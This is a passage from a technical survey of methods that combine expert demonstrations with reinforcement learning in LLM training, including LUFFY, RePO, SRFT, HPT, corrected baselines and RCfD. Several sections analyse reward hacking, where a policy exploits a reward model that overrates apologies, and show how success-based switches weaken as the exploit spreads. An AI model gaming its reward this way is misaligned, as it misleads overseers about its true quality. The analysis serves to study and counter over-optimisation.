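Without shaping, the token with probability 0.5 gets 25 times the push of the token with probability 0.01. With shaping, the less likely token gets a slightly larger push than the other. The push is strongest, at about 0.23, for tokens with a probability of about 0.08. A token with probability 0.001 still gets a push of only 0.01, a hundredth of what it would get in supervised fine-tuning. LUFFY therefore concentrates on expert tokens to which the policy gives a low but not negligible probability.

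LUFFY also removes the KL penalty and PPO's clipping. Yan and colleagues dropped clipping for both the policy's own tokens and the expert's because it blocked large updates towards unfamiliar behaviour. With these constraints removed, only the expert responses pull the policy towards any particular kind of text.

### Results on mathematics

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model for 500 updates on about 45,000 problems with R1 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

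| Method | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier reinforcement learning method | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same problems | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with an imitation loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that LUFFY gains 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 points on other tasks over the best earlier method in each category, but those methods used different training problems. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same problems, LUFFY gains 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 points on other tasks.

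The run with an imitation loss used the same mix of seven policy solutions and one expert solution per problem, but added an ordinary supervised loss on the expert solution. It did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and its responses grew longer than R1's. The supervised loss pushes hardest on the least likely tokens and still applies after the policy can solve the problem, whereas LUFFY does neither. A different weight on the imitation loss might have narrowed the gap.

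LUFFY also brought the policy's wording much closer to the demonstrations. Its solutions to 1,000 held-out problems scored 44.8 against R1's on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, compared with 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 57.5 after supervised fine-tuning. The policy's entropy, and so the variety of its answers, stayed higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where entropy fell almost to zero after about 200 updates.

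Removing parts of the method shows that the expert response was not enough by itself:

| Version | Mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5% |
| Ordinary, with shaping | 42.0% |
| Ordinary, without clipping | 44.9% |
| Expert response added | 44.4% |
| Expert response and shaping | 47.8% |
| Expert response and shaping, without clipping (LUFFY) | 50.1% |

Adding the expert response without shaping lowered accuracy by about a point. Shaping and the removal of clipping helped only when the group included an expert response. A constant of 0.1 in the shaping function gave the best accuracy among five values from 0.05 to 0.5, and the others did noticeably worse.

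Yan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at mathematics, on an easy and a hard set of problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but its training reward fell to zero on the hard one, where the policy almost never found a correct answer. With LUFFY, the training reward rose on both. After training on the easy set, LUFFY's average test accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

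### Corrected baselines

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that two software bugs had made the supervised models in these comparisons weaker than they should have been. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a program split a large batch into smaller pieces to save memory, the library could pass on the gradient from the first piece and silently discard the rest. The other bug gave each piece equal weight, regardless of how many tokens it contained.

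LUFFY ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the supervised models it was compared with. With both bugs fixed, the results on the same base model and training problems were:

| Method | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| LUFFY, as first reported | 50.1% | 57.8% |
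| LUFFY, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 58.0% |

Corrected supervised fine-tuning beat LUFFY in mathematics even without reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards also removed LUFFY's apparent advantage outside mathematics. The LUFFY rerun used a single random seed, but its 10.7-point deficit is far larger than the variation between seeds in the corrected runs. The comparisons for Prefix-RFT and MOER used the same faulty figure of 48.2%, so their apparent leads over supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning disappear too.

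The corrected comparison undermines the weak-model result even more. On the tests used for every method, corrected supervised fine-tuning brought Llama 3.1 8B to 33.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.7%. The best method that mixed the two kinds of training reached 21.5%. Llama had seen little mathematics in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning taught it enough that about 60% of its attempts were correct when reinforcement learning began. LUFFY's training reward began near zero and hardly rose.

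LUFFY also needs a large supply of demonstrations. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) tested it with only 128 expert solutions, along with thousands of problems that had answers but no solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, LUFFY averaged 37.9% in mathematics, below the 39.8% from reinforcement learning with a well-chosen learning rate. It solved 55.9% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 59.7% for reinforcement learning, which suggests that it explored less.

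For mathematics with an answer checker, then, demonstrations seem to work better as preparation for online training than as part of the scored group. This may not hold for learned rewards. With a checker, a policy that drifts far from R1's style loses no reward as long as its answers are correct, but the same drift could lead to responses that a reward model scores wrongly.

### Rephrasing the expert response

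Setlur and colleagues objected to training directly on expert text that the policy was very unlikely to produce, because the importance ratios make the gradients noisy and clipping the ratios makes the gradients biased. In *RePO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by showing the policy the question and the expert's solution, then asking it to understand the reasoning and rewrite it in its own style.

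RePO first samples a group of responses. If the share of failed responses reaches a set threshold, RePO replaces the lowest-scoring response with the rewritten solution. GRPO then treats that solution as one of the policy's own, with a ratio that starts at 1. If the threshold isn't reached, the group stays unchanged.

The rewritten text should use more familiar words, but it is not truly on-policy, because the policy was given the expert's solution when writing it. A crucial step may still be very unlikely when the policy is given only the question. Since the ratio starts at 1, the gradient for a token in such a step is nearly the full supervised fine-tuning gradient, multiplied by the advantage.

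Xia and colleagues compared the methods on 18,000 harder problems from LUFFY's training data. LUFFY collapsed, with exploding gradients and less than 1% accuracy on each of six mathematics tests. On one of those tests, MATH-500, RePO raised the accuracy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from 43.6% to 78.2%. Xia and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy's vocabulary and R1's. But the policy's tokeniser can encode R1's text without loss, so the low probability the policy assigns to that text seems a more likely cause. Training settings probably mattered as well, because Yan and colleagues had trained the same model with LUFFY on the full set of problems without a collapse.

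A second experiment tested general knowledge. After training on 11,000 graduate-level questions that required no calculation, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored as follows on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions:

| Method | GPQA |
|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 59.2% |
| LUFFY | 49.8% |
| RePO | 61.8% |

RePO also taught the model financial knowledge with less damage to its other skills than supervised fine-tuning caused. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 75.1% to 69.2% after RePO and to 41.7% after supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that training on expert knowledge does less damage when the policy puts it in its own words, though the comparison with LUFFY also reflects RePO's rule of using expert help only when most attempts fail. Rephrasing could be counterproductive if the aim is to preserve an expert's way of writing, because it removes the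 style along with the unfamiliar wording.

All these tasks had reference answers, so RePO could check whether a response was right. Neither RePO nor LUFFY shows what happens when the score is unreliable.

### When the policy outscores the expert

A learned reward model, unlike an answer checker, may not give the expert response the top score. Suppose the policy has learned to exploit a reward model that overrates apologies. It writes seven apologetic summaries of the beach post, each scoring 0.9, and the expert summary scores 0.6. The group mean is 0.8625, so the expert summary has an advantage of −0.26 and each apologetic summary has +0.04. Training then makes the expert summary less likely.

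*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls GRPO's push away from below-average responses negative learning. The example itself is deduced from the formula rather than from an experiment. Yan and colleagues list tasks without verifiable rewards as a limitation of their work.

For one demonstration and seven policy responses, the demonstration's advantage is

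$$A_E = \frac{7}{8}\,\big(r_E - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $r_E$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the policy's responses. The pull towards the demonstration weakens as the policy's scores rise, vanishes when they match the demonstration's, and then reverses. A KL penalty or an imitation loss doesn't behave like this, because neither depends on the reward model's opinion of the demonstration.

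The demonstration would also reinforce the exploit. Without the demonstration, the seven apologetic summaries would all have advantages of zero. Adding the low-scoring human summary lowers the mean score and gives each of them a positive advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, makes the problem worse. If seven scores are equal and one is lower, the lower one always gets an advantage of about −2.65, regardless of the size of the gap. A human summary that scored 0.89 against seven scores of 0.9 would get the same penalty as one that scored 0.6.

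Policy shaping would then direct much of the negative push at expert tokens with a probability of around 0.08, the kind it was meant to help the model learn. PPO's clipping would limit the damage if LUFFY still applied it to expert tokens. The ratio equals the token's probability, and with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a negative advantage has no effect on a token whose ratio is below 0.8.

A negative advantage for the demonstration can be correct. If the policy's summaries really are better, as they often were in the Reddit experiments, moving away from the human summary is an improvement. The formula can't distinguish this case from exploitation, because both produce the same scores.

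Setting a negative advantage for the demonstration to zero and leaving its score out of the group mean would prevent both harmful effects, but the demonstration would stop influencing the policy once the policy outscored it. RePO's threshold would have a similar result. Seven responses that scored 0.9 would not count as failures, so RePO would never bring in the expert's knowledge.

### Reference responses without a checkable answer

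The closest experiment to this case is in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, where Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models for open-ended writing. Their reference-augmented GRPO samples eight responses to each prompt, adds the reference response from the dataset, and computes advantages over all nine. It keeps a weak KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

The reward is neither an answer check nor a model trained on human comparisons. It comes from the probabilities that two frozen models give to a response. One is a general model, and the other is the same model after supervised fine-tuning on good writing. For a token with probability $p$ under the fine-tuned model and $q$ under the general one, the reward is

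$$\log p + 3\,(1-p)^2 \log\frac{p}{q}$$

and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The first term alone would favour the most predictable text, since a policy maximises it by always choosing the likeliest token. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias, and they found that it reduced variety in practice. The second term rewards less predictable tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Like a learned reward model, this reward is open to exploitation, so the experiment is more relevant to over-optimisation than one with an answer checker.

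They expect the reference to raise the group mean and so penalise trivial responses. The reference must outscore those responses for this to work, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose writers choose between two words 80% and 20% of the time, and the fine-tuned model has learned these probabilities exactly. Under the first term, the writers' choices score −0.50 on average. The program samples the policy's responses at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likelier words. If the policy is still the same as the fine-tuned model, it picks the common word about 88% of the time and scores −0.39 on average. The policy would therefore outscore the writers even though it had learned their probabilities exactly, and the reference would have a negative advantage.

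The second term can restore the intended order. If the general model gave the rarer word a probability of only 5%, the writers' average score would be 0.02 and the policy's −0.09. Whether training moves the policy toward or away from the reference therefore depends on the design of the reward.

The measured effect of the reference was small. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 75.9 with the reference and 75.2 without it on nine writing tests judged by other language models. Nearly half of the difference came from one test of open-ended questions, where the score rose from 78.2 to 81.1. On two tests, the model scored slightly lower with the reference than without it.

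These scores show that a reference response can be added to the group without obvious harm when the policy can exploit the reward. They don't show how often the reference scored below the group mean, or what would happen once the policy learned to exploit a reward model trained on human preferences. The training program already computes the reference's advantage at every update, so logging its sign would show when training started to push the policy away from the demonstrations.

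## How much to imitate, and when

When a reference response joins the scored group, the scores determine how strongly the policy imitates it. Other methods set the amount of imitation directly. Their update for a prompt $x$ at training step $k$ has the general form

$$a_k(x)\,\nabla J_{\text{RL}}(x) \;+\; b_k(x)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first term is the reinforcement learning gradient on the policy's own responses, and the second is the supervised gradient on the tokens of a stored expert response. The weights $a$ and $b$ can depend on the prompt and how long training has run, and $w_t$ can vary by token. The plain imitation loss sets $a = 1$, $b = \lambda$ and $w_t = 1$ throughout.

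Nearly all the evidence on choosing these weights comes from mathematics problems where an answer checker provides the reward. For example, a policy might attempt two problems eight times each, getting six attempts right on the easy problem and none on the hard one.

### Rules for setting the weight

A fixed weight gives both problems the same amount of imitation. On the hard problem, GRPO learns nothing from eight failures, so the expert response supplies the whole update. On the easy problem, the imitation term keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's wording, although the policy can already reach the answer without it.

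A decaying imitation weight starts high and falls on a schedule. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) uses one in CHORD-μ, the simpler version of its method. Easy and hard problems both get a lot of imitation early and little later. If the policy still can't solve a hard problem when the weight runs out, it gets no more help from the demonstrations.

The other version, CHORD-φ, fixes the overall weight and varies $w_t$ with the policy's uncertainty about each token. Suppose that $w_t = p(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$. The push on the token's logit is then $p(1-p)^2$, which is 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. Supervised fine-tuning would give 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. This weight avoids large corrections where the policy gives the expert's token a very low probability. On the hard problem, however, those tokens may be the steps the policy needs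 to learn. LUFFY without policy shaping had the same weakness.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, set the weight by the policy's entropy $H$. SRFT maximises a sum of four parts:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + J_{\text{demo}} + w_{+}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)\big]$$

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{+} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

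The first part is an imitation loss. The second, $J_{\text{demo}}$, scores the expert response alongside the policy's own responses, as LUFFY does. The last two raise the probability of the policy's correct responses $y^{+}$ and lower that of its wrong ones $y^{-}$. The weight on the imitation loss, $w_{\text{SFT}}$, is small when entropy is high, so that unfamiliar expert text disrupts an uncertain policy less. The weight on correct responses, $w_{+}$, is small when entropy is low, because reinforcing them would lower entropy further.

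At an entropy of 0.3, $w_{\text{SFT}}$ is 0.37 and $w_{+}$ is 0.13. These weights do not depend on whether the policy solved the problem, but $J_{\text{demo}}$ does. If the expert response is grouped with the eight attempts, its advantage is 2.83 on the hard problem and 0.53 on the easy one. SRFT also makes all eight wrong attempts at the hard problem less probable, whereas GRPO alone would give them zero advantage.

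A success switch makes the choice separately for each prompt. In the version from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, the policy makes eight attempts and an answer checker gives the success rate $P$. The weights are then

$$(a,b) = \begin{cases}(0,1) & \text{if } P \le \gamma\\ (1,0) & \text{if } P > \gamma\end{cases}$$

Lv and colleagues call this Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), though some later papers call it UPT. Lv and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 for Qwen models and to 2/8 for Llama. The easy problem gets pure reinforcement learning and the hard one pure imitation. When $\gamma$ is 0, the policy imitates only if all eight attempts fail, so imitation on a given problem gradually becomes less frequent as the policy improves. A policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts fails all eight on about 66% of visits to the problem, while one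 that succeeds in 25% fails all eight on about 10%.

ReLIFT applies a similar rule in alternating phases. According to Limozin and colleagues, it finds problems the policy cannot solve, fine-tunes the policy only on expert solutions to those problems, and then resumes reinforcement learning.

Here are the weights on the plain imitation term, supposing a fixed weight of 0.1, a decaying weight halfway from 0.5 to zero, and an entropy of 0.3:

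| Rule | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decaying weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entropy weight (SRFT) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Success switch (HPT) | 0 | 1 |
| Failed problems only (ReLIFT) | 0 | 1, in the next supervised phase |

Two related methods change how the signals reach the policy. UFT combines them in one loss and gives the policy parts of a solution as hints. According to Yu and colleagues, BRIDGE (unrelated to Macuglia and colleagues' algorithm of the same name) confines the supervised updates to small add-on networks called adapters.

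### Does the weight need to adapt?

Fu and colleagues tested SRFT's entropy weights by replacing each with a constant of 1. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 59.1% to 55.1% when they replaced the imitation weight, $w_{\text{SFT}}$, and to 56.2% when they replaced the weight on correct responses. But $w_{\text{SFT}}$ never exceeds 0.5, so replacing it with 1 at least doubled the weight on imitation, and a smaller constant such as 0.3 might have done as well as the formula.

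The evidence for the success switch is somewhat better. In Lv and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% when they used imitation only on problems where all eight attempts failed. The average was 38.7% when they also used imitation on problems with one success, and 39.0% when they used it on those with up to two. One likely reason is that GRPO has no signal when every attempt fails, so switching to imitation loses nothing, whereas a higher threshold discards groups that contain a correct attempt, which are often the most informative. Replacing ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LUFFY's loss on the failed problems lowered the average to 38.1%.

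*LAPO* (2026) averages the policy's logits with those of a fine-tuned model instead of adding an imitation loss. Adapting the strength of the mixing gave almost the same final accuracy on MATH as keeping it fixed. The choice of guiding model mattered more. The version that used the model from before fine-tuning started much lower and never quite caught up.

### Mixing the signals or training in sequence

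All these rules combine imitation and exploration in the same stage of training. The alternative is to finish supervised fine-tuning first and then use reinforcement learning alone. Papers favouring each approach report opposite results.

Fu and colleagues give two arguments for mixing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning instead of running them in sequence. First, expert solutions may not be the best ones for the policy to learn, so a long supervised stage can leave it at a poor starting point. Second, reinforcement learning may then erase part of what the policy learned in that stage. They found that reinforcement learning moved the policy back towards the base model, which they interpreted as a sign that fine-tuning had moved it too far. A run with 350 supervised updates also got temporarily worse when reinforcement learning began.

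SRFT's reported score was 59.1%, compared with 54.5% for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues reported 52.7% for HPT and 46.5% for the same sequence on six tests. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* found that CHORD-μ beat this sequence on reasoning and tool use, whether the supervised stage was light or more thorough.

If training proceeds in stages, their order matters a great deal. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues reached 52.5% with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave 49.4%, and adding supervised fine-tuning afterwards reduced this to 37.4%.

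Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion about mixing. They fine-tuned models on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips problems where all attempts succeed or all fail. The mixed methods trained on 37,000 problems with expert solutions. An answer checker supplied the reward.

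| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 74.3% | 3.0% |
| LUFFY | 72.7% | 8.5% |
| HPT | 60.0% | 12.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 68.7% |

The Qwen figures in the first three rows are estimates of the accuracy each run would approach with unlimited training. SRFT was unstable, with fluctuations 2.6 times as large as those of plain reinforcement learning.

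The ranking also depended on the base model. HPT converged better than the other reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the test problems were easy. After Ding and colleagues removed problems too similar to the training data, 2,157 were left, and 1,317 of those came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Small differences in the overall score may therefore understate differences on hard problems.

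### Were the comparisons fair?

In the main comparison, supervised fine-tuning had about 24 times as many expert solutions as the mixed methods. Ding and colleagues reran the mixed methods on the full set of 889,000 solutions, and the sequential approach still performed better. However, the rerun used batches of 64 and stopped after 400 updates, so it covered at most 25,600 problems, or about 3% of the set.

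Two other results are better evidence against the objection about data. On Llama, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions reached 24.2%, twice HPT's score with access to 37,000. Those 1,000 solutions were long and carefully chosen, so quality may explain part of the difference. Limozin and colleagues trained the sequence on the same 46,000 problems and expert solutions as the original SRFT and HPT runs. It averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with the published 53.2% for SRFT and 52.7% for HPT. They also retrained ReLIFT, which reached 48.8% in a single run.

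The methods also used different amounts of compute in the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning and LUFFY reached about 71.5% within 25 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), when supervised fine-tuning was still at 69.8%. Both soon levelled off, while the supervised run continued to more than 1,000 exaFLOPs. So a team with a small compute budget might reasonably prefer a mixed method.

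A short sequence can also use little compute, though. Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement learning stage to 50 updates and still averaged 55.6%. The whole sequence took about 36 exaFLOPs, against 67 for LUFFY and 88 for ReLIFT. They did not publish how much compute the full 500-update version used.

Much of SRFT's original lead over supervised fine-tuning alone came from how the baseline was tuned. Fu and colleagues trained that baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced it at 48.3% on a set of six tests, then raised it to 53.8% with the usual settings, which cut SRFT's margin from 7.6 points to 2.1.

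SRFT still leads outside mathematics, with 62.5% on three tests of science and general knowledge against 59.9% for the corrected sequence. But the 62.5% comes from Fu and colleagues' own run. The official code was not public, so Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT, which averaged 44.2% in mathematics, nine points below the original result. The lead outside mathematics is therefore weak evidence until it is replicated.

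Limozin and colleagues left open the possibility that a mixed method might also help as a second stage, after thorough fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues tested this by starting several methods from the same fine-tuned model, and DAPO did better than every mixed method. Ordinary GRPO collapsed from that starting point when they used the larger dataset, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered.

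Some evidence still favours simultaneous training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) starts from checkpoints saved during pretraining. At each step, the method computes a reinforcement learning update and a supervised update separately from the same weights, then averages the two. The paper concludes that the signals complement each other because the expert solutions show reasoning the policy would rarely sample, while reinforcement learning prevents the loss of general ability that often follows a separate supervised stage. For mathematics with plenty of expert solutions, though, the evidence is stronger for training in sequence.

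### When to switch

In a sequence, the question of how much to imitate becomes one of when to stop. Ding and colleagues answer it by fitting a curve to accuracy during the reinforcement learning stage. Leaving out a small offset, the curve is

$$P(c) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (c/C)^{-B}}$$

where $c$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ is accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and $A$ is the ceiling. $C$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve.

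More imitation raises the model's score before reinforcement learning but leaves less room for reinforcement learning to improve it. After 360 supervised updates on the largest dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.2% and could gain another 13.4 points. After 7,200 updates, it scored 77.3% and could gain 6.7. The ceilings were 82.5% and 84.0%, so twenty times as much supervised training raised the ceiling by only 1.5 points. The fitted curves missed held-out measurements by about 0.9 points on average, so the higher ceiling is a real gain, but the estimate of its size is probably imprecise.

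Ding and colleagues advise switching from imitation to reinforcement learning once the loss on held-out expert solutions is within 2% of its minimum. Overfitting by up to 10% did little harm, and on their easiest dataset the performance ceiling was highest in that range. Beyond 10%, the policy lost much of its ability to improve. This is consistent with the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage that fine-tuning does to performance on unfamiliar tasks, but cannot fully reverse it once the model has badly overfitted.

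The benefit of a supervised stage also depended on its data. Ding and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 77.3% for reinforcement learning alone, using their strongest version of DAPO. Fine-tuning first on 1,000 solutions did not raise this ceiling. The best ceiling was 79.7% with 102,000 randomly chosen solutions and 82.8% with the same number of solutions to hard problems. The solutions to hard problems were more than twice as long on average, so they also provided more text to learn from.

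### The order used in practice

Developers of open-weight models mostly use supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues cite the technical reports for Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured answers that mixed languages. A first round of supervised fine-tuning fixed these problems and improved performance.

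Agents that use tools also need fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In *ACLArena* (2026), when a model was trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks without this step, the share of correctly formatted actions fell and more responses were cut off at the length limit. The model had not yet learned how to use the search tool.

There is a common practice for learned rewards, but no comparable experiment. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that developers who can train a reliable reward model usually fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning, and that this order typically gives the best reported results. InstructGPT and the Reddit summarisers were trained in this order. Ding and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

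### Why success is a risky signal with a reward model

HPT and ReLIFT stop imitating where the policy succeeds. This makes sense with a reliable checker, because a correct answer shows that the policy no longer needs the expert's solution. The checker's usual mistakes also do little harm. Ding and colleagues found that their checker sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format. During training, such an error would trigger unnecessary imitation and reduce exploration somewhat.

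A reward model makes the opposite error: it overrates some bad outputs, and training pushes the policy to produce more of them. To use the switch on summaries, a developer would have to choose a cut-off score for success, such as the average score of the demonstrations. Suppose that at first 20% of the policy's summaries are good, and 90% of these pass the cut-off. Another 1% are bad but contain an apology that the reward model overrates, and all of these pass. The measured success rate is 19%, and nearly all the summaries that pass are good.

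Now suppose training leads the policy to apologise in 60% of its summaries, while only 10% are good. The success rate has risen to 69%, although good summaries are half as common as before. With eight attempts per prompt and a threshold of 2/8, the switch would have selected imitation on 82% of prompts at the start but would now select it on about 1%. The demonstrations therefore constrain the policy less as it exploits the reward model more.

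The other rules would fail in different ways. A decaying weight does not depend on the score, but it is lowest late in training, which is when Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. SRFT's imitation weight would rise if the policy settled on one form of apology, because entropy would drop, but it would not respond to apologies worded in many different ways. It also can never exceed 0.5. A fixed weight does not weaken as the exploit spreads, but a small one does little against a large error in the score, as in the earlier example of a bad response mistakenly scored 5.

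A safer switch would use a measure that the policy is not trained on, such as occasional human ratings or a second reward model trained on different comparisons. If the training score rose while the second measure fell, the program would bring the demonstrations back. The switch could still miss an exploit that both reward models scored highly.

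## Matching the demonstrations' reward instead of their words

A success switch fails when the policy reaches the cut-off by exploiting the reward model. A different remedy changes which score the policy should aim for. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), which replaces the reward with

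$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_E)\big)^2$$

Here $y_E$ is the stored demonstration for the prompt and $r$ is an ordinary reward model. The training program scores the demonstration and the policy's response with $r$, computes the squared difference between the scores, and updates the policy with PPO. The demonstration affects the update only through its score.

### Scoring above the demonstration

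Suppose the poster's own summary of the beach trip scores 0.6. Here is the reward for four possible summaries from the policy under three objectives:

| Reward model's score | Maximise the score | Cap it at 0.6 | RCfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.09 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.00 |

A cap removes the incentive to go beyond 0.6, but it gives scores of 0.6 and 1.6 the same value, so it doesn't bring back a policy that has already overshot. RCfD does, and its pull grows with the distance from 0.6. It ranks the summary that scored 1.6 below the one that scored 0.2 because 1.6 is further from 0.6.

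The formula depends only on the difference between the policy's score and the demonstration's score on the same prompt. It is highest when the two scores are equal, so RCfD in effect trains the policy to score the same as the demonstrations.

The objective also favours consistent scores, because the average penalty on a prompt is the squared gap between the policy's mean score and the demonstration's, plus the variance of the policy's scores. If the demonstration scores 0.6, a policy whose summaries score 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half has the right mean but still incurs an average penalty of 0.25. If the experts' scores vary on similar prompts, the policy minimises the average penalty by always scoring their average, so the objective doesn't quite train it to reproduce the spread of human scores.

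### Three experiments

Rita and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks, each with a reward that a policy can exploit. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the results by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text looked human-written. They warn that its answers depend heavily on the question's wording, and that it is mainly useful for detecting extreme failures.

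In the first task, the policy continued passages from Wikipedia. The reward was the average log-probability per token under a frozen language model, which favours predictable text. Naturalness runs from 0 to 1:

| Text | Log-probability per token | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.95 | 0.73 |
| Before training | −2.28 | 0.20 |
| Before training, tuned sampling | −1.96 | 0.33 |
| Maximising the reward | −0.19 | 0.01 |
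| RCfD | −1.94 | 0.33 |

The policy that maximised the reward kept repeating the same sentences, which raised the typical probability of a token to 83%, compared with 14% in human text. RCfD prevented this and matched the human score almost exactly, but changing how the untrained model sampled its words worked equally well. Text from both methods was still far less natural than human text, despite matching the human score.

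The second task was to complete positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, with a learned sentiment classifier as the reward:

| Text | Classifier's score | Judged positive | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximising the reward | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
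| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

This is the clearest case of over-optimisation, and RCfD prevented most of the damage. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ did slightly better on both of the judge's measures, even though its policy scored half a point above the human reviews. Exceeding the demonstrations' score was therefore harmless here as long as something else restrained the policy. RCfD's advantage is that it has no coefficient to tune, whereas finding a good $\beta$ took a series of training runs.

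The third task, summarising Reddit posts, is the closest to ordinary RLHF, because the reward model had learned from human comparisons. The demonstrations were the summaries that labellers had preferred in 22,000 pairs:

| Text | Reward model's score | Tokens | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
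| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Maximising the reward | 5.64 | 95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.12$ | 3.92 | 136 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Maximising, with tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| RCfD, also matching length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Plain reward maximisation did not collapse, so there was little visible over-optimisation for RCfD to prevent. Rita and colleagues suggest the reward model was good enough to avoid it. The judge also rated the untrained model as more natural than the demonstrations, so its naturalness scores are a poor measure of closeness to good human writing.

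RCfD matched the demonstrations' score to within 0.03 points, but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues added a second reward for matching the demonstration's length, which brought the summaries down to 39 tokens. Maximising the score with a carefully weighted length penalty came equally close to the demonstrations on the judge's measures. RCfD didn't need that weight, but the researchers still had to notice that the summaries were too long.

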